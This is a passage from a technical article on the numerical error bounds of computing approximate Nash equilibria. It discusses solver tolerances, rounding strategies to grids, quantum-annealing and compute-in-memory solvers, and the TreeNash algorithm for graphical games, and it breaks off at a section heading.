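Solvers relax these conditions automatically. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) reports that Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, by default lets constraints fail by up to 10⁻⁶ and treats a number as whole if it is within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number.

If the constraints in the Mangasarian–Stone program have tolerance τ, a row may earn α + τ, which adds up to τ to the bound on the row player's regret. The probabilities cause a larger problem. Some may be as low as −τ, and their sum may differ from 1 by τ, so the output isn't quite a mixed strategy. The usual repair is to set negative entries to zero and divide the rest by their new total. With m actions, as many as m − 1 entries could be negative, and the repair can shift up to mτ of probability. This changes the expected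 payoff of each of the opponent's actions by up to mτ.

Repairing the opponent's probabilities can change both a player's best available payoff and their current payoff, and repairing the player's own probabilities can change the current payoff again, so regret may rise by about 3mτ. With 1,000 actions and a tolerance of one millionth, that is 0.003, or 3,000 times the tolerance. This figure is pessimistic because nearly every probability would have to be wrong by the full tolerance to reach it. Still, the tolerance alone is not a valid ε, because the regret can exceed it.

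Switches add their own errors. A switch that the solver reports as 1 may be 0.99999, which allows the action a probability of about 0.00001 however low its payoff. With 1,000 actions, these small probabilities could add about 0.01 to a player's regret. The well-supported guarantee also fails until we set them to zero, which moves up to 0.01 of probability to other actions and changes the opponent's payoffs.

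It is better to repair the strategies first and then compute every player's regret from the original payoff table. This replaces the worst-case bound with the actual ε. For two Gurobi-based methods, Černý and colleagues measured an ε of around 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ on payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, close to the solver's tolerances. Their games had few actions per player, so the factor of m had little room to matter. (Rounding the probabilities to a coarse grid is a much larger change of the same kind.)

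### Replacing products with new variables

We can also remove the products by treating each one as a separate unknown. Let P_ij be the probability that the players choose row i and column j. Expected payoffs are then linear in P. But the players choose independently only if P_ij = x_i y_j in every cell, and this condition contains the same products as before. We can impose a weaker condition, but this adds slack.

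Ahmadi and Zhang studied a relaxation of this kind. They put x and y into one list and consider the table of all products of two entries from it. A table of true products has rank 1, meaning that it has only one non-zero eigenvalue, and is positive semidefinite, meaning that no eigenvalue is negative. The relaxation drops the rank condition but still requires the table to be positive semidefinite. This gives a semidefinite program, which computers can solve to high accuracy in polynomial time. On its own, the program is almost useless, because every pair of strategies satisfies it in any game with payoffs between 0 and 1. Ahmadi and Zhang therefore add conditions that every table of true products meets. One of these requires P to be a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random device recommends an action to each player and neither gains by disobeying.

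If the solution has rank 1, its x and y form an exact equilibrium. Otherwise, ε is at most the total variation distance between P and independent play with the same x and y, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over all cells. This bound holds because P satisfies the equilibrium inequalities, and replacing it with independent play changes an expected payoff by no more than this distance.

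The standards game shows how this gap arises. Suppose both players follow a shared coin flip, choosing the old standard on heads and the new one on tails. Neither gains by deviating, so this solution, which has rank 2, is feasible for the relaxation. If the players instead mix independently, choosing each standard with probability 1/2, they choose different standards half the time. The total variation distance between the coordinated and independent distributions is 1/2, and each player could gain 0.225 by always choosing the new standard.

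In general, a rank-2 solution corresponds to a biased coin that selects the strategy pair (a, b) with probability σ and the pair (c, d) otherwise. In cell (i, j), P differs from independent play by σ(1 − σ)(a_i − c_i)(b_j − d_j). Since σ(1 − σ) is at most 1/4, and the absolute values of a_i − c_i and of b_j − d_j each sum to at most 2, the absolute differences over all cells sum to at most 1, which gives ε ≤ 1/2. Ahmadi and Zhang tighten this bound to 5/11, and to 1/3 for symmetric games. When both players have m actions, their bound for higher ranks is m times the sum of all the eigenvalues except the largest.

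In strictly competitive games, including zero-sum games, every solution of the strengthened relaxation yields an exact equilibrium. In general games, Ahmadi and Zhang knew of no polynomial-time method that always finds a rank-2 solution, so 5/11 and 1/3 were not guarantees for a complete algorithm. In experiments, their search procedures achieved an average ε of around 0.001, well below both constants. Li and Li's later algorithm guarantees an ε below 1/3 for every two-player game.

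### Three or more players

With three players, as in the game with irrational probabilities, even the payoff of a single action contains products. If the other two players use probabilities y and z, the first player's action i earns

Σ_j Σ_k y_j z_k u₁(i, j, k),

where j and k run over the other players' actions and u₁ is the first player's payoff table. The Mangasarian–Stone argument still works. Fischer and Gupte give each player an upper limit, maximise the sum of the expected payoffs minus the sum of the limits, and again obtain a maximum of 0. But the constraints are no longer linear.

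Ganzfried's 2020 method introduces a new variable for each product of two probabilities, then multiplies those variables by further probabilities when there are more players, so every constraint contains products of at most two variables. For n players with m actions each, the number of variables for probabilities and their products is (1 + m)ⁿ − 1 − mⁿ. Three players with ten actions each need 330, of which 30 are the original probabilities. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) uses fewer variables. With four players, it adds them only for the products of probabilities of players 1 and 2 and of players 3 and 4, because multiplying one of these by a single probability gives any product of three.

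The equations that define the new variables also hold only to within the solver's tolerance. In a three-player game, an action's expected payoff is a sum over m² products, and with n players the sum has mⁿ⁻¹ terms. If each of the m² products is wrong by τ, the payoff could be wrong by m²τ. Ganzfried's experiments in 2020 used a tolerance of 0.0001, so with five actions the error could reach 0.0025. Older solvers added a further error because they could handle such problems only by replacing each product with a piecewise-linear approximation.

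Newer solvers enclose each product between linear bounds, known as McCormick envelopes, and tighten them as needed. If y and z each lie between 0 and 1, their product w must satisfy w ≥ 0, w ≥ y + z − 1, w ≤ y and w ≤ z. At y = z = 1/2 these bounds allow anything from 0 to 1/2, while the true product is 1/4. Halving the interval for each probability reduces the largest possible error from 1/4 to 1/16. Spatial branch-and-bound repeatedly divides the range of possible strategies into smaller regions in this way, solves the easier linear problem in each, and discards any region that this problem rules out.

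### What the recent solvers achieved

Fischer and Gupte found that their solver usually reached a point of value 0 quickly, then spent most of its time proving that no point had a higher value. Since this was already known, they added a constraint that the objective be non-negative and stopped at the first solution. On ten random games with five players and ten actions each, this took 209 seconds on average, compared with 564 for the best of three methods they tested from Gambit, a standard game theory package. An unsolved game counted as 900 seconds. With five players and five actions, their method and Gambit's best took about the same time. The mixed-integer versions were far slower. On games with three players and ten actions, the fastest averaged 150 seconds, compared with 0.36 for the version without switches.

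Černý and colleagues also avoid switches but keep an objective, the largest product ω. A local search first finds a point where ω is small. Branch-and-bound then starts from that point and can discard any region where ω must be larger. A program with only constraints would have no objective value to compare, so it could not discard regions this way. The method is complete, meaning it always finds an equilibrium given enough time. If we stop it early, the current ω limits the regret.

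They chose their test games carefully because success on random games can be misleading. When payoffs are drawn independently at random, the probability that a game has an equilibrium without randomisation approaches about 63% as the number of actions grows. Of five types of game from a popular generator, only graphical games, in which a player's payoff depends only on the actions of neighbours in a network, consistently lacked a simple solution. The frequency of simple solutions in random games weakens the evidence from Fischer and Gupte's tests, though they also tested games with negatively correlated payoffs, which earlier researchers had found hard.

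With a limit of one hour per game, two earlier complete methods solved 19 and 20 of 96 graphical games. The new method solved all 96, in some cases with an ε several orders of magnitude smaller. The largest games had only six players with six actions each. Beyond that size, the main obstacle becomes the payoff table, which grows exponentially with the number of players.

Ganzfried's 2025 paper also replaces switches with complementarity conditions. On random games with three players and six actions, the average time fell from 18.9 seconds to 7.0, even though the tolerance was a hundred times stricter. The main test was three-player Kuhn poker, in which each player puts in one chip, receives one card from a deck of four, and can bet one more chip. After removing clearly inferior actions, such as folding the highest card, the solver took 2.47 seconds to find an equilibrium in which no player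 could gain more than 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ chips by deviating. The only Gambit method that succeeded took 43 seconds, and its answer left a possible gain of 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ chips, perhaps partly because Gambit's display rounds probabilities to four significant digits. But on the full game, Ganzfried's program found nothing in 24 hours, while Gambit found an answer in about two and a half minutes.

The 2026 follow-up traces much of this difficulty to variables without finite limits. Each complementarity condition multiplies an action's probability by its shortfall, and the original program allowed shortfalls of any size. Linear bounds on a product are weak when one factor has no upper limit. But no shortfall can exceed the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, which is 6 chips in this game. Ganzfried proved similar limits for the program's other unbounded variables. All eight versions of the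 program with at least one set of limits solved the full game in under 17 seconds, while the version without limits found no solution in 300 seconds. Tighter limits did not always help. The fastest version took 0.64 seconds with one simple set of limits, and adding another simple set slowed it to 16.3 seconds. Each version was run once, on one game, so their ranking may not carry over to other games.

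In all eight solutions, no player could gain as much as 10⁻¹² chips by deviating. Ganzfried describes these checks as numerical rather than exact. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so even the earlier figure of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ does not prove that the regret is zero.

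## Rounding probabilities and payoffs in a game table: the error bound step by step

A solver's tolerance causes unintended rounding, but people also round strategies on purpose. They may want to store a strategy in a few digits, draw actions with a simple randomising device, or reduce infinitely many strategies to a finite list that a computer can search. They usually do this by keeping only grid strategies, whose probabilities are whole multiples of 1/k (tenths, if k = 10). A bound on the resulting regret lets us choose k before we know the equilibrium.

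### Replacing one player's strategy at a time

The total variation distance between two strategies is the amount of probability we have to move to turn one into the other. To get from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), we move 1/30 from each of the last two actions to the first, so the distance is 1/15.

Suppose we round every player's strategy in a three-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1. We want to know how far this can shift the expected payoff of one particular action a of player 1. Write x for the original strategies, x̂ for the rounded ones and Δ_j for the distance between player j's two strategies. We replace player 2's strategy first and player 3's second:

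u₁(a, x₂, x₃) → u₁(a, x̂₂, x₃) → u₁(a, x̂₂, x̂₃).

During the first replacement, player 3's strategy stays fixed. Each action of player 2 therefore gives player 1 a fixed expected payoff between 0 and 1, and player 1's payoff is the average of these numbers, weighted by player 2's probabilities. The replacement moves a total probability of Δ₂ between player 2's actions. Since no two of the numbers differ by more than 1, the average changes by at most Δ₂. The second replacement works the same way, with x̂₂ now fixed, and changes the payoff by at most Δ₃. With n players there are n − 1 replacements, so

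|u_i(a, x̂_−i) − u_i(a, x_−i)| ≤ Σ_{j≠i} Δ_j.

The products of probabilities that make games with three or more players hard to solve do not complicate the error bound here, because each replacement changes only one factor.

To bound the regret, let S be the sum on the right and suppose that x is an exact equilibrium. Every action that player i uses in x earns the same payoff V, and no other action earns more. After rounding, each action used in x earns at least V − S and no action earns more than V + S, so the actions used in x are all within 2S of the best. If the rounded strategy uses only those actions, the player's regret is at most 2S, and the profile is even a well-supported 2S-equilibrium.

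Rounding should leave unused actions at probability zero, because even a tiny probability on a very bad action would make the well-supported guarantee useless. Without this restriction, a player's own rounding can lower that player's payoff by up to Δ_i, and the regret bound becomes 2S + Δ_i.

### Rounding to a grid

Rounding each probability to the nearest multiple of 1/k may not produce a strategy, because the results may not sum to 1. With k = 10, three probabilities of 1/3 all become 0.3, which sum to only 0.9. A better method rounds every probability down, then adds 1/k to the probabilities of the actions that lost the most until the total is 1. An action with probability 0 loses nothing when rounded down, so it stays at 0.

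To bound how far this can move a strategy, we measure the losses in steps of 1/k. Suppose s actions lose something and their losses add up to r steps, where r is a whole number because the original probabilities sum to 1. The r actions that receive a step have the largest losses, so their average loss is at least the overall average, r/s. They therefore end up above their original probabilities by at most 1 − r/s steps on average. The total increase is at most r(1 − r/s) steps, which reaches its maximum of s/4 when r = s/2. Since s is at most m, careful rounding moves a strategy by a total variation distance of at most m/(4k).

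Each of the n − 1 opponents contributes this much to S, and the regret is at most 2S, so

regret ≤ (n − 1)m/(2k).

Rock-paper-scissors shows how much room the bound leaves. Count a win as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3. Rounding to tenths gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), with the extra tenth on rock. If both players use this strategy, the actions earn:

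- rock: 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5,
- paper: 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.55,
- scissors: 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.45.

The mixture earns 0.5, so each player has a regret of 0.05, while the bound is 3/20 = 0.15. Scissors earns 0.1 less than paper, so the profile is well-supported for ε = 0.1. A finer grid isn't always better for a particular game. With k = 9, the equilibrium lies exactly on the grid, so the regret is zero.

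For two players with 100 actions each and a target of ε = 0.01, the bound requires 100/(2k) ≤ 0.01, so k must be at least 5,000. Four decimal places are more than enough to store such a strategy. Searching the grid is much harder, because each player has more than 10²¹⁰ grid strategies, compared with 66 in rock-paper-scissors with k = 10.

### The published versions of the bound

In *Discretized Multinomial Distributions and Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2008) prove that rounding each probability of an exact equilibrium to a multiple of ε/(2nm) gives an ε-Nash equilibrium, provided that no probability moves by more than ε/(2nm) and unused actions stay at zero.

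Their proof replaces all the strategies at once. For each player, they draw an original action and a rounded action together so that the two agree as often as possible. The probability that they disagree then equals the total variation distance. The chance that at least one player's two actions disagree is at most the sum of these distances, and payoffs can change only when that happens. With their step size, the sum is at most ε/2, so no action's payoff changes by more than ε/2.

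In the example with two players and 100 actions, their step corresponds to k = 40,000, which is eight times the figure above. The difference comes from three factors of two. The first comes from counting both players instead of only the opponent. The second comes from allowing any rounding within one step, although careful rounding moves at most half as much probability. The third comes from bounding the total variation distance by the sum of the absolute differences instead of half that sum. As the number of players grows, the first factor approaches 1, so the ratio falls towards four.

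The difference hardly matters for their purpose, which is to show that some suitable grid profile exists. They then find one by trying every combination. If the number of actions per player is fixed and N is the size of the payoff table, the search takes time N^{O(log((log N)/ε))}, which is slightly worse than polynomial. The search is impractical even for small games. Ten players with two actions each have a table of 10,240 numbers. For ε = 0.1, their step gives each player 401 grid strategies, or about 10²⁶ profiles in total. The tighter bound allows k = 90 and reduces this to about 4 × 10¹⁹, which is still far too many to try.

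Chen and colleagues study a cruder method for two players, which cuts off each probability after P binary digits and divides by the new total. They prove that the regret is at most 3m/2^P. For 100 actions and ε = 0.01, this bound requires 15 binary digits, compared with 13 for careful rounding. The factor of 3 comes from counting the opponent's rounding twice and the player's own rounding once. Since cutting off digits never gives positive probability to an unused action, the argument above would reduce the factor to 2.

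The bound also helps show that finding the first (1 + c)·log₂ m binary digits of every probability in an exact equilibrium, for any fixed c above 0, is as hard as finding a two-player equilibrium exactly. With those digits, this rounding would give an ε of at most 3/m^c, and Chen and colleagues had already shown that reaching an ε of that order is PPAD-complete. The number of digits is small, since log₂ m is only about 10 with 1,000 actions.

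### Whether the error really grows with the number of actions

In rock-paper-scissors, the actual regret was a third of the bound, so the factor of m might come from a loose proof. To test this, we can give the opponent an action for every way the rounding could go wrong.

Suppose the row player has an even number m of rows, and the column player has one action for each set of m/2 rows. The column player gets 1 if the row player's choice is in the set and 0 otherwise, and the row player gets the opposite. In equilibrium, the row player chooses each row with probability 1/m, and every column has an expected payoff of 1/2. We choose k so that 1/m falls halfway between two adjacent multiples of 1/k.

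With four rows and k = 6, for example, each probability of 1/4 is one and a half steps of 1/6, and careful rounding gives (2/6, 2/6, 1/6, 1/6). The column player can now earn 2/3 by betting on the first two rows, but 1/3 by betting on the last two. In general, the best column gains m/(4k) and the opposite one loses m/(4k). If the column player mixed these two columns equally in the original equilibrium, one now earns m/(2k) less than the other, which is exactly the well-supported bound. Ordinary regret can also reach this bound if the row player's payoff is the same everywhere. An equilibrium can then have the column player always bet on the last two rows, and rounding leaves a regret of 1/3, which is m/(2k).

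In the zero-sum version, no other grid strategy would help the row player. Every row's probability differs from 1/m by at least half a grid step. Take the m/2 rows with the highest probabilities. Either all of them are above 1/m or all the remaining rows are below it, so the top half has a total probability of at least 1/2 + m/(4k). The column player can get at least this much by betting on those rows. Whatever the column player does, some row holds the column player's payoff to 1/2 or less. In a zero-sum game, the two regrets add up to the difference between the most the column player can get against the row player's strategy and the least the row player can hold the column player to. The regrets therefore sum to at least m/(4k), so at least one player's regret is m/(8k) or more, whatever profile we choose.

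The growth is real, but this opponent is enormous. With 100 rows, the column player needs about 10²⁹ actions. A much smaller opponent can do the same damage if we commit to a rounding rule in advance, because two columns are enough: one for the rows that the rule will round up and one for the rest. If we instead choose at random which half to round up, the errors mostly cancel. The payoff of any one of these columns then typically changes by about √m/(4k), which for 100 rows is a tenth of the maximum. (Random sampling of actions exploits the same kind of cancellation.)

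### Errors in the payoffs

Suppose every entry in the payoff table is wrong by at most γ. An expected payoff is a weighted average of entries, so it is also wrong by at most γ, whatever the number of players or actions. Regret is the difference between two expected payoffs. In the worst case one is too high and the other too low, so the regret changes by at most 2γ.

In the ticket game from the first section, rounding the payoffs to the nearest quarter changes 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.75, so γ is 0.1. In the equilibrium of the rounded game, the passenger buys with probability 0.75 and the inspector checks with probability 0.5. With the true payoffs, buying earns 0.6 and dodging 0.5, while checking earns 0.8 and skipping 0.75. Each player's regret is 0.025, well below the limit of 0.2.

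Rounding during the calculation can cause a much larger error. To find the expected payoff of a row, a computer multiplies each of the opponent's probabilities by a table entry and adds up the products. Suppose an opponent chooses each of 100 columns with probability 0.01, and a row pays 0.4 against all of them. The expected payoff is 0.4, but each product is 0.004, which rounds to 0 at two decimal places, so the computed total is 0. Rounding the table entries to two decimal places would have caused no error, and rounding only the final sum would have caused an error of at most 0.005.

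Errors in the table entries are weighted by probabilities that sum to 1, so together they change an expected payoff by no more than the largest single error. Errors in the products of probabilities are not scaled down this way and can accumulate, as they did for the solvers that give each product its own variable. If each product is wrong by up to ρ, the error in an action's expected payoff can reach mⁿ⁻¹ρ, and the error in the calculated regret can reach twice that.

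Ordinary floating-point arithmetic largely avoids this problem. It keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so small products get small errors. In standard double precision, the errors from multiplying and adding 1,000 terms total at most about 10⁻¹³. Fixed-point and analogue hardware lack this protection.

### One error budget

We can now add these errors together. Suppose a solver stops when, by its own calculation, every action in use is within η of the best. It works from a table with errors of up to γ and rounds each product with an error of up to ρ. We then round its probabilities to steps of 1/k without bringing unused actions into play. The final profile is a well-supported ε-equilibrium of the true game for

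ε = η + 2γ + 2mⁿ⁻¹ρ + (n − 1)m/(2k).

Here are the figures for games with 100 actions per player:

| Source of error | Bound | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver stops at η = 0.001 | η | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Payoffs to three decimals, γ = 0.0005 | 2γ | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Products to six decimals, ρ = 0.0000005 | 2mⁿ⁻¹ρ | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Probabilities to four decimals, k = 10,000 | (n − 1)m/(2k) | 0.005 | 0.01 |
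| Total | | 0.0071 | 0.022 |

Adding a third player doubles the error from the grid but multiplies the error from the products by 100. Two more decimal places in the products would bring that error back to 0.0001. More precise payoffs would lower the error bound by at most 0.001, so payoff precision should not be the first thing to improve.

The budget applies when the solver's η is a well-supported slack. If η bounds only ordinary regret, rounding a player's own strategy may move probability from a good action to a bad one. The last term then rises to (2n − 1)m/(4k), which is 0.0075 for two players and 0.0125 for three.

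### Making a profile well-supported

The replacement argument also extends the conversion that Chen and colleagues gave for two players. If every player's regret in a profile is at most η, then, as before, each player's actions that fall more than t short of the best have total probability at most η/t. Deleting them therefore moves each player's strategy by a total variation distance of at most η/t.

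Replacing the n − 1 opponents' strategies one at a time shifts the payoff of any action by at most (n − 1)η/t. An action that was within t of the best is therefore now within

t + 2(n − 1)η/t.

A small t removes more of the bad actions but moves more probability. The best compromise is t = √(2(n − 1)η), which gives a well-supported slack of √(8(n − 1)η). A well-supported slack of ε therefore requires an initial regret η of at most ε²/(8(n − 1)). For two players, this is the ε²/8 of Chen and colleagues. For ten players and ε = 0.1, the initial regret can be at most about 0.00014.

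The formula does not depend on the number of actions, because regret limits the total probability of all bad actions together. If we limited the probability of each one separately and added up m such limits, two players would have to start from a regret of ε²/(8m), which is a hundred times smaller for 100 actions. *Computing Nash Equilibria*, an earlier paper by Chen, Deng and Teng, had this weaker version.

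The bound can also be independent of the number of players if no single opponent has much effect on a player's payoff. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) considers games between two groups, in which each player plays a separate two-player game against every member of the other group and receives the sum of the payoffs. If the other group has 500 members, each of these games pays at most 1/500, so a change in one opponent's strategy has little effect. Converting an ε-Nash equilibrium of such a game into a well-supported one gives a slack of √ε(√ε + 5), whatever the size of the groups. A slack of 0.0001 becomes about 0.05. With 1,001 players and no such limit on each opponent's influence, the general formula would give 0.89, which is nearly useless.

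### Quantum annealers and the slack-variable formulation

Hardware designers have to work with the grid because a physical device can represent only a limited number of probabilities. Some have tried quantum annealers, machines made by companies such as D-Wave that look for the lowest-energy state of a physical system. A user must first write the problem as a quadratic unconstrained binary optimisation (QUBO), which means minimising a quadratic function of variables that are each 0 or 1, with no constraints.

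Roch, Phan and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantum Annealing Algorithm for Finding Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games*, used an annealer to look for equilibria without randomisation. An ordinary computer first lists each player's best responses to every combination of the neighbours' actions. The annealer then looks for a compatible set of entries, one from each player's list, by minimising a sum of squares. Each square is zero when one requirement holds, so a total of zero identifies an equilibrium. In games with three actions per player and 6 to 12 players, the method found as many equilibria as an exhaustive search in every case but one. It was less reliable in runs with up to 30 players, which also relied on conventional software to split the problem into pieces and improve the annealer's answers. Some games, such as the ticket game, have no equilibrium without randomisation.

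Khan (2021), in *Calculating Nash equilibrium and Nash bargaining solution on quantum annealers*, started instead from the Mangasarian–Stone program, which has constraints as well as an objective. Khan replaced each constraint with a penalty for violating it. Inequalities first had to be turned into equations by adding a slack variable, a non-negative unknown equal to the gap between the two sides. (This slack is different from the slack ε.) Khan tested three games and reported a speed-up of seven to ten times.

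Qian, Ni and colleagues (2024) object in *C-Nash* that this changes the objective, so its minimum may no longer be an equilibrium. A small calculation supports them. The program minimizes the upper limit α, which should be no lower than the payoff of the best action. Suppose the penalty for setting α too low by v is Cv². The violation lowers the objective by v and adds a penalty of Cv², so a small enough violation always reduces the total, which is smallest at v = 1/(2C). With C = 10, α ends up 0.05 too low.

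A larger C reduces this error but increases another. The slack variables consist of binary digits, so they also lie on a grid. If an action needs a slack of 0.37 and the nearest available value is 0.25, the mismatch of 0.12 adds a penalty of 100 × 0.12² = 1.44 when C is 100. A true equilibrium may then score worse than a profile that is not one. The errors come from combining finite penalties with a coarse grid, not from the slack variables themselves.

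The second objection is that these solvers find only equilibria without randomisation, because they represent each probability with a single variable equal to 0 or 1. Annealing itself doesn't impose this limit, since several binary variables could represent one probability. The objective would still be quadratic, but the problem would need more of the annealer's scarce variables and connections.

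### How C-Nash works

C-Nash removes α and β instead of penalising them. At an optimum they equal the payoffs of the best row and the best column, so Qian and colleagues substitute those payoffs and minimise

max(Ay) + max(B'x) − x'(A + B)y.

Qian and colleagues call this form MAX-QUBO and describe the change as lossless. Its objective is the sum of the two players' regrets, so a profile with an objective of f is an f-Nash equilibrium, as with the Mangasarian–Stone program. Because of the maxima, the function is no longer quadratic and will not run on a standard annealer, so they designed a circuit for it.

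The circuit stores the payoffs in a grid of ferroelectric transistors, which keep their state without power. Each cell holds one binary digit and passes a current only if that digit is 1 and both of its inputs are on. The circuit represents a probability as the share of k input lines that are switched on. To multiply 0.25 × 3 × 0.75 with k = 4, it switches on one of four rows and three of four groups of columns. Three cells in each group hold a 1, so nine cells conduct. Each represents 1/16, so the total is 9/16, or 0.5625. The circuit multiplies the numbers where they are stored, which saves the time a normal computer takes to move them between memory and processor.

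Each evaluation has two phases. In the first, the circuit computes the payoffs of all rows and columns, and a tree of comparison circuits passes on the larger of each pair of currents until only the maximum remains. In the second, the circuit computes x'Ay and x'By. Simulated annealing, a search method, randomly raises or lowers probabilities by one step. It keeps every change that reduces the objective and sometimes accepts one that increases it, but less often as the search continues.

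The grid error remains after the lossless substitution. In rock-paper-scissors with k = 10, the lowest value the objective can reach is 0.1, because the only equilibrium lies between grid points. The analogue parts add their own errors. Each comparison circuit has an output offset of 0.25%, and 100 actions need seven levels of comparison, so the maximum could be off by about 1.75% if all the offsets had the same sign.

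A fine grid also takes a lot of space in this design, since each payoff table needs k²m² cells times the number of cells per payoff. With 100 actions, k = 5,000 guarantees an ε of 0.01, but each table would then need 250 billion cells, even if every payoff were 0 or 1.

### What the tests measured

Qian and colleagues compared C-Nash with two D-Wave machines on the three games from the earlier annealing work. These are the percentages of runs that found an equilibrium:

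| Solver | Battle of the Sexes (2 actions) | Bird Game (3 actions) | Modified Prisoner's Dilemma (8 actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Wave 2000Q | 99.62 | 88.16 | no figure |
| D-Wave Advantage 4.1 | 98.04 | 72.36 | 13.30 |
| C-Nash | 100 | 88.94 | 81.90 |

The advertised improvement of up to 68.6% is the difference of 68.6 percentage points in the largest game. In the Bird Game, C-Nash was less than one point ahead of the older D-Wave machine. Over 5,000 runs per game, C-Nash found every equilibrium on the reference list, including those with randomisation, while the D-Wave machines found only some of those without it. Qian and colleagues report that C-Nash reached a solution up to 157.9 times faster than the D-Wave 2000Q and up to 79.0 times faster than the Advantage.

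The D-Wave figures come from published results, and the C-Nash figures come from circuit simulations, with running times estimated from the speed of similar transistor arrays. Qian and colleagues attribute D-Wave's poor result with eight actions to the slack variables, but C-Nash differs in hardware, search method and formulation all at once. Testing their explanation would require running the slack-variable version with the simulated annealing used in C-Nash.

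All three games are also tiny, and the reference list came from Nashpy, a free software library that runs on ordinary computers. The paper justifies special hardware by stating that checking whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete. That result applies to equilibria without randomisation in certain compactly described games, whereas an equilibrium always exists when randomisation is allowed.

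A journal version, *Ferroelectric Compute-in-Memory Framework for Solving Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium* (Qian, Huang and Vardar, 2025), adds a transistor array built for experimental demonstration and a way to simplify the payoff matrices that makes the chip three times smaller. The improvements in success rate and speed are the same as in 2024. *Ferroelectric FET-based Compute-in-Memory Solver for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, a review of such devices, lists three remaining obstacles: the transistors wear out after a limited number of writes, the analogue-to-digital converters take up much of the area and power, and simulated annealing converges slowly on large problems.

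*Mapping Game Theory to Quantum Systems* (Di Gregorio, 2025) also uses a quantum approach, for games on networks in which certain equilibria correspond to independent sets, groups of players with no links between them. An array of neutral atoms can represent such a network because two atoms that are close together cannot both be excited. In simulations of two small networks, the results matched the equilibria an ordinary computer found. The method needs no grid of probabilities because each atom is either excited or not, but it works only for games with this independent-set structure.

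## Games on trees: an error bound that fell from exponential to linear

The rounding bound (n − 1)m/(2k) includes a rounding error for every opponent a player has. In a game with a hundred players, most opponents may have no direct effect on a given player's payoff. For example, a shop loses customers to the shops next door but few to one at the other end of town. A graphical game represents these direct effects as a network, in which two players are linked if either's action can change the other's payoff. Each player's payoff table then covers only the actions of that player and their neighbours.

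*Graphical Models for Game Theory* (Kearns, Littman and Singh, 2001) introduced this network format to shrink the payoff tables. With n players and m actions each, the ordinary format lists mⁿ payoffs per player, while the network format lists only m^(d+1) for a player with d neighbours. For 100 players in a row with two actions each, that is about 10³⁰ numbers per player in the ordinary format and 792 in total in the network format. The equilibria are the same in both. Players at opposite ends of the row still affect each other, but only through the players between them.

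Equilibria can be hard to find even when the tables are small. On general networks, finding an approximate equilibrium is intractable even in two-action games once the slack is below 0.5, according to *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* (2022). Kearns and colleagues concentrated on trees, which are connected networks without loops.

### How TreeNash works

The TreeNash algorithm starts by choosing any player as the root of the tree. Every other player then has exactly one neighbour towards the root. If we fix that neighbour's strategy, the payoffs of the player and everyone beyond them on the branch no longer depend on what the rest of the players do. We can therefore solve their part of the game separately, once for each strategy the neighbour might use. There are infinitely many such strategies, so the practical version of TreeNash allows only grid strategies.

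Suppose three shops in a row decide whether to open on Sunday, and let a, b and c be the probabilities that the first, middle and last shop open. The outer shops depend on the middle shop's customers, so opening earns an outer shop 1 if the middle shop opens and 0 if it doesn't. Staying closed earns it 0.4. The middle shop loses customers to its neighbours, so opening earns it 1 if both are closed, 0.5 if one is open and 0 if both are open. Staying closed earns it 0.5. In every exact equilibrium, b = 0.4 and a + c = 1, which makes all three shops indifferent between opening and staying closed.

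We allow only the probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1, set ε to 0.1 and make the last shop the root. The first shop's table lists the values of a with a regret of at most 0.1 for each b:

| Middle shop's b | Acceptable a |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0, 1/2 or 1 |
| 1 | 1 |

When b is 1/2, opening earns the first shop 0.5 and closing earns 0.4, so even a = 0 has a regret of only 0.1.

This table goes to the middle shop. For every pair of b and c, we look for an a that the first table accepts and that keeps the middle shop's own regret within 0.1. Kearns and colleagues call such an a a witness, and the algorithm stores it for later:

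| Last shop's c | Acceptable b, with its witness |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 (a = 1) or 1 (a = 1) |
| 1/2 | 1/2 (a = 1/2) |
| 1 | 0 (a = 0) or 1/2 (a = 0) |

The last shop now checks its own regret. If b is 0, it has to stay closed (c = 0), but the table pairs b = 0 only with c = 1. If b is 1, it has to open (c = 1), but the table pairs b = 1 only with c = 0. That leaves b = 1/2, which the table allows with any c. If we choose c = 1/2, reading the tables backwards from the root gives b = 1/2 and then a = 1/2. The outer shops each have a regret of 0.05 and the middle shop has none, so this is a 0.05-Nash equilibrium.

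Requiring exact best responses would have left no equilibrium on the grid. At b = 1/2 both outer shops would open for certain, and the middle shop would then prefer to close. The true value of 0.4 is not on the grid, so the tests need some slack.

Any profile that passes the tests is an ε-Nash equilibrium, however coarse the grid, because TreeNash computes each regret from the grid strategies the players use. The error bound only guarantees that the grid contains such a profile. A pessimistic bound therefore adds computing time but does not make the answer worse.

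With a fine enough grid, the tables contain an approximate version of every exact equilibrium. We can then select, for example, the approximate equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Finding the exact equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard even with two players. However, a grid profile that passes the tests may have no exact equilibrium nearby.

TreeNash also has an exact version for two-action games, which stores regions instead of grid points. The first shop's exact table has three pieces: a = 0 for b up to 0.4, any a at b = 0.4, and a = 1 for b from 0.4 up. The number of pieces can multiply from one table to the next, and Kearns and colleagues can only bound it by 3ⁿ. With more actions per player, a fast exact method is unlikely to exist. *Path Polymatrix Games are PPAD-hard* (2020) proves that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-complete on trees with 20 actions per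 player, and even on a single row of players with 400 actions each.

### Where the exponential factor came from

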